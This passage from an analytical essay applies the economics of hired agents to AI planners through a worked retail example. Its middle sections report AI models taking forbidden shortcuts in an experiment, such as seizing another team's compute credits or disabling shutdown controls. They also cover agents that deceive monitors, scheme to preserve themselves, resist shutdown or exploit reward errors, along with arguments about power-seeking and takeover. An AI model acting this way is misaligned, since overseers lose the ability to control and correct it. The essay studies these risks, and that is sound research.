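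A spending cap avoids some of this difficulty because a bank can compare a payment with a number without interpreting anything. The bank also enforces the cap from outside the planner, whereas an instruction in the order to stay under $6m could prove as ineffective as the written ban on collusion.

Monitoring also depends on engineering. Gabison and Xian point out that a principal can monitor an AI agent only if it is designed so that the principal can observe and understand what it does, and that language models may flatter or deceive the people who check them. Kolt goes further and doubts that monitoring designed for people can keep up with agents that act so fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

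## The view that the economics of hired agents does not fit AI

Sceptics doubt that anyone can draw conclusions about AI from the economic models of hired agents that the other two views rely on. The fullest version of this argument is Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), which examines Hanson's claim that research on agency gives little reason to expect disaster from smarter agents. After searching the literature and consulting economists, Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing models provide little evidence either way. They still think that AI agents and employees pose similar problems, and that new models could help to estimate how much AI agents will gain at their principals' expense.

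### What the models assume about the principal

AI risk scenarios usually involve an agent that is more capable than its principal. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was more boundedly rational than the agent, meaning less able to work out the best decision. Economists have had little reason to write such papers, because when they study gaps in ability, they mostly model a principal that is a firm and profits from an individual's mistakes.

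A fully rational principal can protect itself by refusing to delegate. Suppose the retail owner cannot tell projects that return 15% from those that return 4%, but knows how common each kind is. If capital costs 10%, funding every project is profitable as long as the 15% projects make up at least 55% of the spending. Below that share, a rational owner would stop funding the planner, so it would never expect to do worse than by keeping the cash.

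An owner who believes whatever the planner forecasts has no such protection. If the planner forecast 15% on every project but only $3m of the $10m went to good ones, the investments would be worth $7.3m. The owner would lose $2.7m a year while believing it was gaining $5m. Models with fully rational principals exclude this case by assumption, which may partly explain why the losses in them are modest.

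Hanson replied in an online discussion that some models do pair a boundedly rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that the agent's gains are not hugely larger in them. A reader asked him which models he meant and complained of getting only advice on how to search for papers.

Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if it cannot see which one the agent takes. Carlier and Davidson contrast this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask an AI system to reverse ocean acidification and it develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The danger comes from an action nobody had thought of, so a model that lists all the actions in advance leaves it out.

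A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some actions. In one such paper, an employer does not know that a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of the employer's future benefit. The worker does so, and the employer suffers. An owner should fear something similar from a growth mandate. Carlier and Davidson think we learn little from such models, because the result follows almost directly from the assumption.

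If the owner of the retail unit bans every investment that returns less than 10%, the planner can still raise revenue by selling goods below cost. Suppose it starts with $4m in cash, sells stock at 80% of what it paid, and keeps reinvesting the proceeds. It can then buy $20m of stock in total and bring in $16m of revenue. The owner loses the whole $4m, compared with the $2.4m lost on the weak projects.

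An owner who had thought of this could have banned it in one line. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, whom Carlier and Davidson cite, thinks that simple terms in a system's objective can easily prevent harmful actions. He may be right about actions that somebody has foreseen, but no agency model can show that the owner has foreseen them all. This is a bigger problem for lists of forbidden actions than for limits on totals. If the $4m had left the account first, the planner could not have lost it, unless it could borrow.

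### Fragile results and narrow measures

Agency models describe very specific relationships, and their conclusions can change sharply with the assumptions. Carlier and Davidson therefore expect no general answer to how much AI agents will gain at their principals' expense. It will depend on the task and many other details. For example, in Alonso and Matouschek's theory, the best spending cap for a planner that overspends by a fixed amount is far too loose for one that spends whatever it can.

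Agency rents, the usual measure of agency problems, may also miss part of the harm. When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano, he said he didn't think his scenario required AI agents to earn unusually high rents. He expects ordinary rents to accumulate until AI systems have more influence over the future than people do. The models don't cover what agents do with their gains. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, the agency rent is no higher than if she had bought groceries.

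The same gap appears on a small scale in the retail unit. The $2.4m includes what the weak projects cost the owner, but not any later harm the planner could do with the servers and extra agents it had acquired.

These sceptics worry less about the absence of wages. Most models assume that agents work because the principal pays them, and AI systems will probably work without pay. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages in the models, since an AI needs it to run and could use any surplus for its own purposes. This keeps the mathematics intact, but a planner told to grow can use extra computing power to launch more agents and find more projects, so an owner who rewarded it this way would be supporting the expansion they wanted to restrain.

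### Whether anyone can enforce the contract

Economists usually assume that a court will enforce any lawful contract. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong based his objection to Hanson on this assumption. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson had doubted that a child monarch does worse with more capable ministers. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, gave examples of child monarchs who did. Richard III, who was supposed to be the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, the ten-year-old Athitayawong lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days.

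Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour. Hanson's case therefore depends on whether institutions or rivals can restrain powerful AI agents, which Armstrong thinks we cannot count on. He leaves that question for separate study.

Armstrong chose his examples for their outcome, so they cannot show how often capable agents betray their principals. One reader pointed out that the useful comparison is between child rulers and adult ones. If ministers deposed both equally often, the gap in ability between ruler and minister would not seem to matter much. Armstrong's point about institutions doesn't depend on the result of that comparison.

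Carlier and Davidson accept that courts and police might fail against an AI powerful enough to defy them, but they think enforcement is plausible when AI systems are about as clever as people or when other powerful AI systems help. They add that people who could not enforce contracts with AI agents would quickly notice and stop using the agents. That last argument is weak for a growth mandate because the owner may see little sign of a problem, as in the retail unit, where revenue and profit both rise while the planner wastes the owner's money.

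Enforcing the order more strictly would not help this owner either, because the planner already does what the order requires. The owner needs a bank that refuses payments over a limit and suppliers that stop accepting the planner's credentials once the owner cancels them. Armstrong's objection applies to the retail planner only if the planner can get around these controls.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Carlier and Davidson that people make this kind of complaint about economics all the time. He argued that it would count against any theory in any field, because all theories rest on assumptions that nobody can prove and that are often wrong. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their agents can do. If models that leave out this unawareness had failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had strong reason to build better ones.

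Carlier and Davidson replied that they had claimed that the existing models describe different situations, and that people cannot learn from a model about things it leaves out. They denied having called economic theory useless. They conceded that a scenario in which people know far less about their agents' options than ever before departs from past experience, and that this counts against the scenario. But they argued that such a departure would be natural if AI suddenly became much more intelligent than people.

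Hanson is right that it is too easy to point to doubtful assumptions, but the specific gaps remain. The most serious is the shortage of models in which the principal is less capable than the agent. How much these gaps matter depends on the AI. A retail planner that surprises its owner by selling below cost does something human sales managers also do, and economists could model it with familiar tools. Hanson's reply is much less convincing for a system that can outthink everyone who might restrain it.

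### Bostrom's two agency problems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had such a system in mind in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book's ninth chapter, explains that he divides the control problem into two agency problems. A sponsor who pays for an AI project must get its employees to do what the sponsor wants, and the developers must get the AI to do what they want. Bostrom thinks standard management methods can deal with the employees but that controlling the AI will need new ones. A commentary on the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also treats controlling a superintelligent AI as a unique problem.

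Bostrom's division is useful even for ordinary software. A company that rents a retail planner has one agency problem with the supplier and another with the planner, and contracts, fees and lawsuits still work on the supplier. His case for new methods, however, concerns an AI far more capable than people, so it does not show that a spending limit at the bank would fail to stop a retail planner from buying too much advertising.

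### Kolt on incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt argues for new methods without assuming superintelligence. He agrees with the economists that AI agents raise familiar problems of hidden information, unclear authority, doubtful loyalty and delegation to further agents, but he doubts that the familiar remedies will solve them. His argument is theoretical, and he concludes only that these remedies might fail.

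Kolt first considers incentive design, which takes place mainly before the agent starts work. Like Lemley and Casey, he doubts that AI agents have the self-interest that profit shares and penalties rely on, and he warns against building it in. He is cautious about this doubt, and in the 2025 version of his article he called the evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest "limited (though growing)".

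Monitoring, which happens while the agent works, is rarely complete even when the agent is a person, because principals often hire agents for skills they lack themselves. AI agents are harder to monitor because they are fast, work at scale and behave unpredictably. Kolt gives business decisions in an online shop as an example of work that is hard to evaluate, and the retail owner faces the same difficulty. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a tautology in relying on people to check systems designed to outperform them.

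Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may share the faults of the agents they check, and using them may lead people to trust the system too much. Even good monitoring only identifies problems, so flagging the $4m of weak projects would save nothing unless somebody then stopped the spending.

Enforcement comes afterwards, and Kolt divides it into dismissal, legal penalties and informal sanctions such as a bad reputation. Dismissing an AI agent may be expensive if important work depends on it, and impossible if it can resist being shut down. Penalties and informal sanctions have the same problem as incentives, because the agent may not care about money, freedom or what others think. Designers could build an agent that values its freedom so that the threat of losing it would be effective, but the agent would then have a reason to resist shutdown, making the threat harder for the owner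 to carry out.

Kolt proposes three principles to replace the old remedies. Inclusivity means designing agents to serve a wider range of interests than the user's. Visibility means giving agents identifying labels, logging their activity and improving access for outside auditors. Liability means making the people and companies behind an agent pay for the harm it does. Visibility is a form of monitoring, and liability is an incentive, though it applies to people, who care about money, rather than to the AI. Kolt's proposals therefore depart less from agency theory than his criticism suggests.

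### Competence or motive

Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem. Chief executives who harm shareholders are often disloyal, but he claims that AI agents often do harm because they cannot do the job, especially if the task is unlike anything in their training data. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about company policy in an unfamiliar situation. A bonus would not help, because the agent was already doing its best. AI agents differ from people only in degree here, and Kolt himself cites earlier work on honest incompetence in human agents.

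Some recent failures fit his description. When the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, Claude did the job badly, repeatedly attempted things it could not do and misled staff. But the best agents of 2026 can handle much longer and less familiar tasks, so inability is likely to explain less of what goes wrong.

There is also evidence of failures that more competence would not cure. Rauba and colleagues describe scheming in which an agent may be trying to preserve itself. A comment under Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias describes an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), who gave agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Both agents overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more finely to what the principal could see, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the values from its training. The models are old and the task is artificial,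 but the agents do not seem to have failed because the task was too hard.

Kolt's claim therefore holds in 2026 as a warning that some failures come from a lack of skill, but it is no longer a good general description, and it never fitted over-expansion well. A planner that spends the whole $10m to raise revenue is competently following its order. The fault is in the order, which leaves out the cost of capital.

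More skill may make this worse. Kolt cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents often exploit errors in a reward function, scoring higher than weaker agents on the measure they were given but lower on what the designers wanted. A more skilful retail planner might likewise find more ways to buy revenue. But skill can also include understanding what people mean, and a planner that was good at this might infer that the owner did not want revenue at any price. These arguments do not show which effect would be larger.

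### Where the three views part

Evidence could help to settle five points on which the three views disagree:

- Why does the planner expand? Researchers could change the order while leaving the surplus cash alone, and see whether more capable models overspend more or less.
- Do limits on its resources hold? Tests could count how often a planner with a capped budget finds credit, splits its orders or spends through another agent's account.
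- Is a planner cheaper to watch than a manager? The relevant figure is the full cost of finding and stopping a weak project, including the reviewer's time and the false alarms.
- Does the prospect of replacement or a bad record change its behaviour? A trial could tell some planners that poor results will end their use, and tell others nothing.
- Can any form of pay improve its choices? A reward would have to reduce spending on weak projects without also discouraging the good ones.

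## Does it matter why the planner expands?

The retail unit's owner loses $2.4m a year whatever the planner's reasons for overspending, but those reasons matter when the owner chooses a remedy. New instructions can remove a reason that came from the old ones, but not one the planner would have had anyway.

### What managers gain from size

Economists usually explain over-expansion by what managers gain from it. William Baumol, in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), proposed that managers of large companies try to maximise sales as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders. One of his reasons was that executives' salaries seemed to follow the scale of a business more closely than its profitability. Oliver Williamson, in *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964), argued that managers like some kinds of spending, especially on staff, because it brings them salary,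 security, status and power. Jensen's 1986 account also relied on pay and power, and added the free cash flow that lets managers act on these motives.

In all three accounts, managers benefit from size regardless of what the owners asked for. Suppose a human manager runs the retail unit, and the owner starts judging the manager on value created instead of revenue. The $4m of weak projects now counts against the manager. But a bigger unit still brings more staff, a safer job and a better case for a raise. If the manager values these more than a good evaluation, the spending continues.

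### Resources as a means to almost any goal

A planner that expands instrumentally, renting servers only because they help it raise revenue, seems easier to redirect than the manager. But some AI safety researchers argue that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for so many goals that almost any capable agent will seek them, which they call instrumental convergence. If they are right, a planner given a new order may seek the extra resources just as much as before.

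Alexander Turner and colleagues published an early mathematical version of this argument in 2021. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that they used the standard reinforcement learning setting, in which an agent moves endlessly through a finite set of states and tries to collect as much reward as it can, with later rewards counting for less. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad questioned in 2024 whether anyone had shown that agents in general tend to seek power. Tarsney set out to prove a version of the claim that assumes less about what the agent wants.

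He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or to give outcomes a wide range of probabilities. His agent gives each outcome a value and picks the option with the highest expected value. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws these values at random. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high value, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

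Tarsney proves that an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions, meaning the one that leaves open everything the other does and something more. For example, suppose position A lets the agent choose between two outcomes, and position B offers the same two and a third. If no two outcomes have the same value, the third is the agent's favourite one time in three, and then it must choose B. Otherwise it can get its favourite from either position, and Tarsney assumes that it picks between them at random. It therefore chooses B two thirds of the time.

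He also proves the stronger result that an agent with any preferences at all is practically certain to choose extra power if that power improves its chances at whatever it tries, as extra money might. The agent will also accept a small enough risk to get it.

These results have limited use for prediction, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will tend to do. His proof compares two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the rest. The table shows the agent's chance of a good outcome.

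| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Raises one outcome to 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that accepts every outcome but one seeks protection against that outcome, while the agent that accepts only one outcome seeks a better chance of reaching it. In the retail unit, a planner with a modest target might similarly prefer a cash reserve, while one ordered to double revenue might prefer a large, risky expansion. We have to know something about a planner's goal to predict which resources it will seek.

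The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would prefer any other position to it, and Tarsney argues that most would also find nearly absolute power tempting. His results therefore apply more to a future AI that could overpower everyone else than to a retail planner surrounded by banks, suppliers and competitors.

Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have anything like random goals, or that giving them good ones will be hard. His results show little about how strong the tendency to seek power is. An agent might also be averse to seeking power, perhaps because of its training. He leaves open when an agent that seeks power would want to take it from others.

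### What a new order can change

The owner of the retail unit knows the planner's goal, having written the order. If the owner switches to a modest revenue target that the good projects are certain to meet, a manager who likes size would still want the other $4m, but a planner with no aim beyond the order would have no reason to keep it. Rewriting the order therefore works better on such a planner than on a manager.

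The planner is indifferent, so it would have no reason to return the $4m either. The order should therefore also specify what happens to the surplus.

Uncertainty about reaching the target is harder to deal with. Suppose the planner has a 95% chance of reaching the target with $6m and a 97% chance with $10m. If it cares only about reaching the target, it will spend the extra $4m for those two percentage points. It would even accept up to a 2% risk of wrecking the plan to get the money, since 98% of 97% is still slightly more than 95%. The target limits how much revenue the planner seeks, but not how much it will spend to make reaching the target more likely. The owner could state what chance of success is good enough, or make the planner count the cost of the money, as a capital charge does.

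An order with no stopping point, such as to raise revenue as far as possible, gives the planner a reason to pursue any project that brings in another customer. It will keep seeking resources until it runs out of such projects. The same is true of an order to raise profit. The new order must include either a point at which more resources stop helping or a price high enough that they aren't worth having.

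All this assumes that the planner has no goals besides the order to grow, which needs evidence from real systems.

### Ten models and a useful shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, in which ten language models were given seven routine jobs to do through a computer terminal. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions was useful but against the rules.

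In one job, a team has too few cloud-computing credits to keep its services running at full speed. The model can scale down the services and ask for an extension, but it also has a tool for taking another team's credits, which requires the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut is to use a privileged account to get computing time, override a maintenance block, or disable the controls that will shut a machine down.

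Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues wrote eight versions of each job and ran every model three times on each version, for 1,680 runs in total, or 210 per version. Programs checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the results did not depend on the models' own reports. The researchers also added two cases by hand.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), but not all of these were violations, because two versions allowed it. The counts below follow from the total and the published differences between versions.

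| Version | Shortcut taken (of 210 runs) |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague rule | 14 |
| Baseline, with the task called critical | 4 |
| Task called critical, and nothing carries over afterwards | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

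Where the rule was clear and the official route open, the models broke it in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

Comparing the two permitted versions gives the most direct evidence about motives. The models took the shortcut in 17 runs when it was useful and in 1 when it was not, a fall of 7.6 percentage points. Both versions allowed it, so the rules cannot explain the difference. Models that wanted credits or computing time for their own sake should have kept taking them. The result fits agents that treat resources as a means to an end, although several of the shortcuts involved keeping a machine or process running rather than acquiring anything.

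Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the count from 4 to 37. The models usually tried the official procedure first. In the credits job, scaling down the services still left the team 500 credits short. The remaining services risked slowing down within six hours, but the extension would take 72 hours. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. An owner who sets a revenue target and then withholds the money needed to reach it would put a planner in much the same position.

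Calling the task critical made no difference, with 4 cases of misconduct in each version. Monitoring did not visibly deter the models either. The *Instrumental Choices* website reports that misconduct rose by one percentage point when the work was monitored, which is two extra runs and could easily be chance. The baseline also had only 4 cases, so there was little misconduct for monitoring to prevent.

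The models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86 cases, while the other eight models together took the shortcut in 2.2% of their runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, but with 168 runs each, their true rates could be as high as about 2%. An owner therefore learns more from testing the model it plans to use than from the average for all ten. The cases were also unevenly spread across tasks, with 37 coming from the credits job.

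In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help. They reran the two Gemini models on three jobs with the official route blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking rules, a specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report that the job was blocked, which counted as finishing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved much more than Gemini 3 Flash.

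These results are more encouraging for written instructions than those of the market simulations, where a written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. The ban may have failed because colluding raised the profit the firms were told to maximise, whereas a model with an approved way to stop can obey the rule and still finish its job. This suggests that the retail owner could give an order that allows the planner to report "the target cannot be reached with good projects". However, each condition had only eighteen runs, and one model filed the report only after it had broken the rule.

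Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues list several limits of their study. They observed behaviour, not goals, so the behaviour could have other causes. The jobs were short and simplified, with no live users, long-running memory, teams of agents or irreversible consequences. Violations were rare, and there were few repetitions. They found only 11 runs in which a model clearly recognised a test, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

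The experiment supports the idea that models stop pursuing resources that don't help them finish a job. Its main gap is that it didn't test an order that can never be finished, such as a growth mandate.

### Habits copied from managers

Darapaneni and colleagues may be right that a planner has no desire to build an empire, but it could still overspend because it learned to invest from people who had that desire.

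In *AI in Corporate Governance*, Nikolov, Schürhoff and Wagner (2025) asked whether a machine can infer a company's goals from its managers' decisions. They trained one on a large set of firms' investment and financing decisions. It learned from the managers to underestimate the shadow cost of capital, the cost a decision implicitly assigns to the money it uses. The bias remained after they accounted for financial frictions, intangible assets, behavioural factors, and environmental and social aims.

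The team has described the result in different ways. In Schürhoff's presentation of *AI in Corporate Governance*, managers appear to underestimate investment costs, which leads them to invest too much and explore too little. HEC Paris' seminar abstract for *AI in Corporate Governance* (2025) also attributes the error to the investment decisions and presents AI as a way to uncover and correct it. On this reading, the AI is mainly an instrument for measuring managers. Either way, a planner trained to imitate those decisions could pick up the error without wanting status, security or a higher salary.

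The cost depends on the size of the error. Suppose the retail planner believes capital costs 8% when it costs 10%. It would accept a $1m project that returns 9% a year for ever, valuing it at $1.125m when it is worth only $0.9m to the owner, a loss of 10 cents on the dollar. It would still reject the projects that return 4%, which lose 60 cents on the dollar, unless it thought capital cost less than 4%. A copied habit could therefore cause a steady loss, but it would have to be extreme to explain the whole $2.4m.

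The records could also teach a planner to invest too little. NBER's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, which describes research by Gormsen and Huber, explains that firms have to estimate their cost of capital and may get it badly wrong. They can also demand a different return from their projects. Gormsen and Huber connect these required returns to missing investment, and a planner trained on firms that demand too high a return would learn to do the same. A language model may not pick up investment habits the same way as a machine trained directly on company accounts, though.

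A copied habit would partly survive a new order, much as a manager's taste for size does. If the owner told a planner with this habit to fund only projects that earn more than the cost of capital, it would follow the order but set that cost too low. The habit would be easier to correct than a manager's motive, because the owner could write "10%" in the order or have a separate program do the calculation. A planner that had only copied a mistake would have no reason to argue for a lower figure or inflate the forecasts so that weak projects passed, as a manager who gained from expansion would.

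### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could give planners the same cash and the same list of projects and vary only the instruction. The projects would need known returns, including some at 8% or 9% so that small errors about the cost of capital would show up. The experiment could take place in a simulated business such as Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending-machine company. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that the planner will fund projects that lose the owner money.

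| Order | Resources only as a means | Copied habit | Taste for size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grow revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reach a target that good projects are certain to meet | No | No | Yes |
| Create value for the owner, with the planner estimating the cost of capital | No | Yes | Yes |
| Create value for the owner, with capital at 10% | No | No | Yes |

The target order would have to tell the planner to return any surplus, or an indifferent planner might spend it and appear to prefer a larger size. To check where a habit came from, researchers could train one copy of a model on managers' past decisions and compare it with a copy that lacks this training. Human managers could play the same game, which would test whether their overspending persists after a change of target as much as Baumol and Williamson would expect.

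The runs should be long enough for a planner to build up servers, staff or helper agents and then reach a point where it no longer needs them. A planner that acquires resources only as a means should then give them up, unless keeping them is free. If it kept them at a cost under all four orders, rewriting the order would work no better than it does on a manager, and the owner would have to take the money out of the planner's control.

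## Payout rules, spending limits and debt

An owner who doubts that a new order will stop the overspending can put the surplus out of the planner's reach. Companies do this to managers with dividends, share buybacks, internal budgets and debt. None requires the owner to know why the agent expands. But each stops some good projects along with the bad, and each fails if the agent can replace the money from another source.

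### Why Jensen preferred debt to dividends

Jensen thought that paying out cash restrains managers because it leaves them with less to spend and makes the firm raise outside money the next time it wants to invest. Bankers, analysts and investors then examine its plans. A firm that pays for everything from its own cash avoids this examination.

A dividend or buyback pays out this year's surplus but leaves managers in control of next year's. They can announce a "permanent" dividend increase, but Jensen called such promises weak because managers can cut the dividend later. The share price usually falls sharply when they do, which discourages cuts but doesn't prevent them.

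His alternative was for the firm to give its shareholders debt in exchange for some of their shares. The shareholders then hold a hard claim, meaning a right to fixed payments that they can enforce in bankruptcy court. The argument depends on the exchange, because a firm that borrows money and keeps it gives its managers more to spend.

Jensen supported this with more than a dozen studies of share prices around announcements of such transactions. When firms swapped common shares for debt, prices rose by 21.9% over two days. Prices fell, by up to 9.9%, in most transactions that reduced debt or raised new equity. They also fell when firms sold new debt for cash, which fits his view that the benefit comes from committing future cash and not from borrowing itself. Tax could explain part of the pattern, since interest is deductible, but prices also rose after some exchanges with no tax effect.

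Jung, Kim and Stulz, in *Investment Opportunities, Managerial Discretion, and the Security Issue Decision*, found that among firms that sold new shares, those without good investment opportunities had a stronger price reaction and later invested more. However, an exchange of shares for debt may also raise the share price because investors take it as a sign that managers are confident about future earnings.

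Jensen did not recommend debt for every firm. A fast-growing firm with many good projects and no free cash flow gains little from it, because it has to keep asking investors for money anyway. Debt helps more when a firm has a lot of cash and little prospect of growth, and most when it ought to shrink. The retail unit falls between these cases, with $6m of good projects a year and $4m left over.

### The good projects a rule gives up

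René Stulz (1990), in *Managerial Discretion and Optimal Financing Policies*, analysed the drawback of keeping managers short of cash. In his model, shareholders cannot observe the firm's cash flow or its investments, and managers like to invest as much as possible. Managers therefore always say that they need more money, and shareholders do not believe them even when it is true. As a result, managers invest too little when cash is scarce and too much when it is plentiful. Debt and payouts can reduce overinvestment, but only by worsening underinvestment.

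The retail unit has the same problem if the supply of good projects varies. Suppose the owner takes $4m every year. In a normal year, this saves the $2.4m that the planner would have wasted. In a rich year, when all $10m could earn 15%, the last $4m would have been worth $6m, so the owner forgoes a gain of $2m.

If *p* is the share of rich years, the rule's average benefit per year, in millions of dollars, is

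2.4(1 − p) − 2p = 2.4 − 4.4p.

This is positive as long as *p* is below about 55%. If one year in five is rich, the owner gains about $1.5m a year on average. The owner only needs to know roughly how often rich years occur, not which kind of year it is.

Arya, Fellingham and colleagues argue that limiting managers' resources can also weaken their incentive to look for projects. Economists use the term "slack" for resources that managers can divert to their own comfort. In standard models, the principal should sometimes refuse a profitable project to limit slack, but the hope of enjoying some can make a manager search harder for projects. This drawback probably doesn't apply to the retail planner, which has no use for comfort and already searches for anything that raises revenue.

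The $2m is lost only if the retail unit cannot get the money back in time. A company that has paid out its cash can still raise more for a good project, and the retail unit might be able to do the same. The difficulty is letting the planner raise money for good projects but not for weak ones.

### Why the ranking of creditors matters

*Debt and Seniority* (Hart and Moore, 1994) showed how debt can sort projects in this way. If managers could issue new debt that ranked ahead of the old, they could borrow against the firm's existing business to pay for almost anything, because a new lender would get its money back even if the project failed. If the old debt is senior, its holders get paid first, and the new lender has to rely on whatever is left.

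Their firm has an existing business worth *Y*, owes a senior debt *d*, and finds a project that costs *i* and returns *r*. It has too little cash of its own to pay for the project. A new lender can collect at most Y + r − d, so the manager can raise the money only if

Y + r − d ≥ i.

The retail unit's $4m of extra projects illustrate this. They are worth $6m in a rich year and $1.6m in a normal one. If the existing business is worth $20m and has no debt, lenders will fund the projects in either year, since even in a normal one there is $21.6m to repay a $4m loan. If the business has $20m of senior debt, new lenders can count only on the projects for repayment, so they fund them in a rich year and refuse in a normal one.

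It is harder to get this right when the owner has to set the debt before knowing what the business will be worth.

| Value of the existing business | Senior debt | Good projects ($6m) | Weak projects ($1.6m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $17m | $20m | Refused | Refused |
| $20m | $20m | Funded | Refused |
| $23m | $20m | Funded | Funded |

Here a debt of $20m allows good projects and blocks weak ones if the business turns out to be worth at least $18m and less than $22.4m. Below this range, the old debt blocks good projects, and above it, the unit has enough spare value to borrow for weak ones. Hart and Moore prove that the best debt level is one at which the marginal project just breaks even. If the existing business is certain to be worth a dollar more, the debt should also rise by a dollar.

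To simplify the mathematics, they assume an "extreme case" in which no affordable payment could persuade the manager not to invest. That assumption describes a planner under a growth mandate rather well. The sorting also doesn't depend on the agent's fears or wishes, because the lenders decide what to refuse.

When they lend, the lenders must be able to tell a project worth $6m from one worth $1.6m, and they must know about the senior debt. A bank would ask about it, but a supplier who lets the planner pay in sixty days may not.

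### A limit the planner can ask to raise

Inside a company, headquarters can do the lender's job. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, studied a division whose manager knows more about its projects than headquarters does. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) summarises their result: the best procedure is an initial spending limit that the manager can raise at the risk of an audit. This procedure only partly removes Stulz's two errors. Harris and Raviv found that the division can still invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it is not.

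For the retail unit, the limit might be $6m, with a check whenever the planner asks for the other $4m. Suppose each check costs $0.3m and is always right, and the planner asks every year because more money always means more revenue. The table shows the owner's average yearly loss compared with funding all the good projects and no others, at no extra cost.

| Share of rich years | Planner spends everything | $4m returned every year | $6m limit with a check |
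| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $2.40m | $0 | $0.30m |
| 20% | $1.92m | $0.40m | $0.30m |
| 50% | $1.20m | $1.00m | $0.30m |
| 80% | $0.48m | $1.60m | $0.30m |
| 100% | $0 | $2.00m | $0.30m |

The check is worth having unless nearly all years are alike. When rich years are rare, the owner does better to take the $4m and ignore all requests. In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, Harris and Raviv (1998) similarly find that headquarters should delegate more when proposals are expensive to investigate, but they assume that the manager wants roughly what headquarters wants. That assumption does not hold for a planner that would spend the whole $10m in any year.

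A manager who expected punishment for a false request would ask only in rich years. If one year in five were rich, the checks would cost an average of $0.06m a year instead of $0.30m. The $0.24m difference is one measure of what the owner loses if the planner is indifferent to punishment. The owner could try a penalty that affects the planner's goal, such as a lower limit next year, but imposing it would cost the owner $0.5m for every $1m of good projects it stopped.

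Malenko extended the theory to a manager who keeps finding projects. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account, refills it over time, and lets the manager pay for small projects from it without an audit. Headquarters audits any project above a set size and, if the project deserves the money, pays for all of it. It audits only large projects because an audit costs the same for any project, while a larger withdrawal from the account does more damage to later investment.

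The account limits total spending, as a monthly budget does, so a planner that split a large project into small ones would avoid the audit but still be subject to the limit.

Headquarters' method of refilling the account is less likely to work on a planner. The manager in Malenko's model values every dollar invested equally, except for preferring to invest sooner. Headquarters refills the account at a rate that offsets this impatience, so the manager gains nothing by funding a weak project today instead of a good one next month, and is willing to wait. A planner that ranks projects by revenue does not value every dollar equally. If a weak project brings in more customers per dollar than a good one, the planner will fund the weak one first however the owner refills the account.

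Malenko also assumes that headquarters is the manager's only source of capital. This is usually true of a company division, but the owner of a planner with its own supplier accounts has to block other sources of capital.

### Windfalls and expiring budgets

All these theories predict that agents with spare money will tend to keep or spend it. This is hard to test because firms often have more cash when they also have better projects. *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) avoids this problem by studying companies that had won money in court for reasons unrelated to their current business, such as a rival's past misconduct over a product they no longer made.

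The study started with 110 companies that newspapers reported as winning or losing awards between 1980 and 1986. It dropped 76 because the case might have affected the company's future business, the award was not in cash, or the details were missing. It then removed firms with small awards, incomplete records or losses in court, which left 11. After taxes and legal fees, the median award was 22% of the firm's assets, and Pennzoil received $2.31 billion from Texaco.

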